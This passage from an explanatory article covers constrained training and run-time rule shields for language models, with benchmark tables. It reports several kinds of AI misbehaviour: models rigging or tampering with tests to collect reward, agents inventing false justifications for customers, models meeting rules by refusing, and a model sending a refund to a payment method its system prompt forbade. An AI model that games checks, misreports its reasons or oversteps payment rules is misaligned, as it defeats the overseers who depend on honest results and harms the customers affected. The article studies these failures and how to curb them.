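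Unlike the limits on crashes and lava, this approach can limit exploits that nobody has named, but the designer needs some way to measure true quality during development. Moskovitz and colleagues also found thresholds within a single run, though they still had to check true quality repeatedly.

### Short answers and correct ones

More recent work applies constraints to reasoning. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with a reward for short answers and constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer is a whole number. The method builds on GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. The main baseline, GDPO, combines the same goals without constraints. The table gives the share of correct answers.

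| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.629 | 0.770 | 0.768 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 | 0.642 | 0.891 |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards combined first | 0.640 | 0.751 | 0.731 |
| Constrained GRPO, each signal scaled first | 0.712 | 0.802 | 0.887 |

With GDPO, the largest model's answers averaged 127 tokens, about half as long as those from the best constrained GRPO version, and more of them were wrong. Training apparently favored brevity over correctness because brevity was easier to improve.

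Constraints alone were not enough, however. The third method in the table has the same constraints as the fourth but did worse than GDPO on the two larger models. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group. If the algorithm combines the reward and costs before this division, raising one multiplier changes the spread and therefore the weight of every other goal. Scaling the reward and each cost separately avoids this.

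### Is it enough to pay nothing for a violation?

A simpler rule sets the reward to zero whenever a check fails. Suppose a coding model can solve 30% of its tasks honestly. It can also rig the tests so that they always pass, but a checker catches 60% of rigged runs. If a passing run gets a reward of 1 and a caught run gets 0, rigging averages 0.4 and honest work averages 0.3, so the model learns to rig every run.

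If the developer instead limits the share of runs caught to 1%, the model can rig at most one run in 60. The zero rule is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1 for being caught, whereas the multiplier can rise to (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 1.17, where rigging no longer yields more reward than not rigging.

If the checker catches more than 70% of rigged runs, the zero rule is enough, and it is stricter than the limit, which allows some rigging. The 70% threshold depends on how hard the tasks are. If the model can't solve a task honestly, any chance of escaping detection makes rigging worthwhile under the zero rule. If the checker catches only 1% of rigged runs, neither rule works, because the model could rig every run and stay within the limit.

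The zero rule can also make learning harder, since an attempt that fails one check gets the same reward as one that fails three. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter driving model. The test score was zero if the car caused a collision, left the drivable area, drove the wrong way or ran a red light. The constrained version allowed each of the first three violations in 1% of cases.

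| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the test score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training the model directly on the test score lowered its test score, so a hard rule used to judge the finished model can be a poor reward for training it.

### Curbing reward hacking in code and mathematics

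When a reliable detector is available, even a fixed penalty can reduce hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model can cheat only by editing a file, so a simple file comparison catches every case. Raising the penalty for cheating during training also reduced hacking on other programming tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout training, without any penalty.

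*IR³* (2026) proposes something closer to a CMDP. It learns a score for how much a response relies on hacking and uses an adjustable multiplier to keep the average score below a ceiling. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses another language model to monitor coding agents during training and penalises suspicious actions. It also makes the environment harder to exploit. In that environment, agents that tampered with the reference tests solved 47% of tasks, compared with 60% overall. Tampering therefore no longer appeared to help, although the gap may also reflect agents tampering more often on hard tasks.

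*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the direction in which training can change a model's parameters. The restriction delayed the model's use of shortcuts on mathematics problems, but it sets no limit on how often the model can use them.

None of these studies documents a leading laboratory using constrained training for a released model. They are research papers, mostly on small open models, so they are weak evidence of what the laboratories do. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes fixed, hand-set weights as common practice for large models. But Moskovitz and colleagues note that some RLHF already adjusts the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model. The weight can rise when the drift passes a threshold and fall when it doesn't, much like a Lagrange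 multiplier.

### Approval before payment

Temporal rules suit agents that call tools, because each call has a name and a place in the sequence. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents may do. "Obtain approval before paying" becomes

¬pay W approval

W means "weak until", so the rule forbids payment until approval arrives, even if it never does. An agent that handles several invoices needs a separate copy of the rule for each one. Otherwise, approval for one invoice would permit payment of all of them.

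*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against such rules before it runs. If a call breaks a rule, the system makes the model generate another. In simulated customer service, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Compliance reaches 100% by design because the system blocks every forbidden call, but this guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote correctly.

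An agent may keep repeating a forbidden call if the shield only blocks it, so *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that also suggests a permitted next step. Claude Opus 5 translated each written manual into temporal rules and limits on what the calls could contain. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. This is a demanding measure, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would score only 59%.

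| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With shield | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Each figure has a standard error of about five to eight points, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. The results point in the same direction across domains and models, which is better evidence that shielding helps, but the shielded agents still failed often.

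Neither system trains the model. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used temporal rules as part of a training reward for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tasks required the model to use simple arithmetic tools in a set order. Half the reward came from the weighted share of rules satisfied, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from similarity to a reference run. On 360 test tasks, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. On patterns absent from training, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

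The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed beyond the other two parts of the reward. The rules were also one term in a weighted sum, so a correct answer could make up for breaking a rule.

Elkoussy and Perez also enforced the rules at run time on seven larger models. Blocking a call with a warning raised average compliance for five of them, even though the agent could override the block by repeating the call. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three models, probably because the agents had no chance to recover. Ending a run early can also do harm in real systems, for example if a payment has gone out but the agent has not yet recorded it.

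### Why language models are a harder case

In Safe RLHF, another network predicts the cost of each response, and the limit applies to that prediction, whereas the office robot's cost was a count of broken decorations. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. Training favours responses with a high reward and a low predicted cost, which can include harmful responses that the cost model misclassifies as safe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can lead a model to systematically exploit small errors in a proxy. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on fresh labels in each round and had people judge the final responses, so errors in the cost model alone do not explain their result. Longer training against a fixed cost model would lack the protection of this retraining.

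Events are also hard to identify in ordinary language. If a manager replies "Looks fine, but check with Dana first", it's unclear whether the agent has obtained approval. Anand and colleagues use a language model to label such text. Small open models did this poorly until the researchers fine-tuned one. Their agents also sometimes invented an "urgent reason" to book business class, which an unreliable labeller could mark as real. Rules about tool calls don't cover false statements to customers, because those statements don't involve a tool call.

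A model can satisfy some rules about its answers by refusing, because a refusal contains nothing to check. Elkoussy and Perez required every name or number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A stricter prompt increased the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that met this rule from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the increase came from refusals. Only 3.4% of all answers were both correct and supported.

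A restriction written in a prompt changes the text that the model reads, but it isn't a constraint, because it doesn't limit what training can reward or which tool calls can run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes limiting how far a model's behaviour can move from limiting how much someone can edit its prompt, since a small edit may change behaviour a great deal. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, the system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for the money in a PayPal account, the model tried to send it there. With the run-time check in place, it refused and passed the case to a person.
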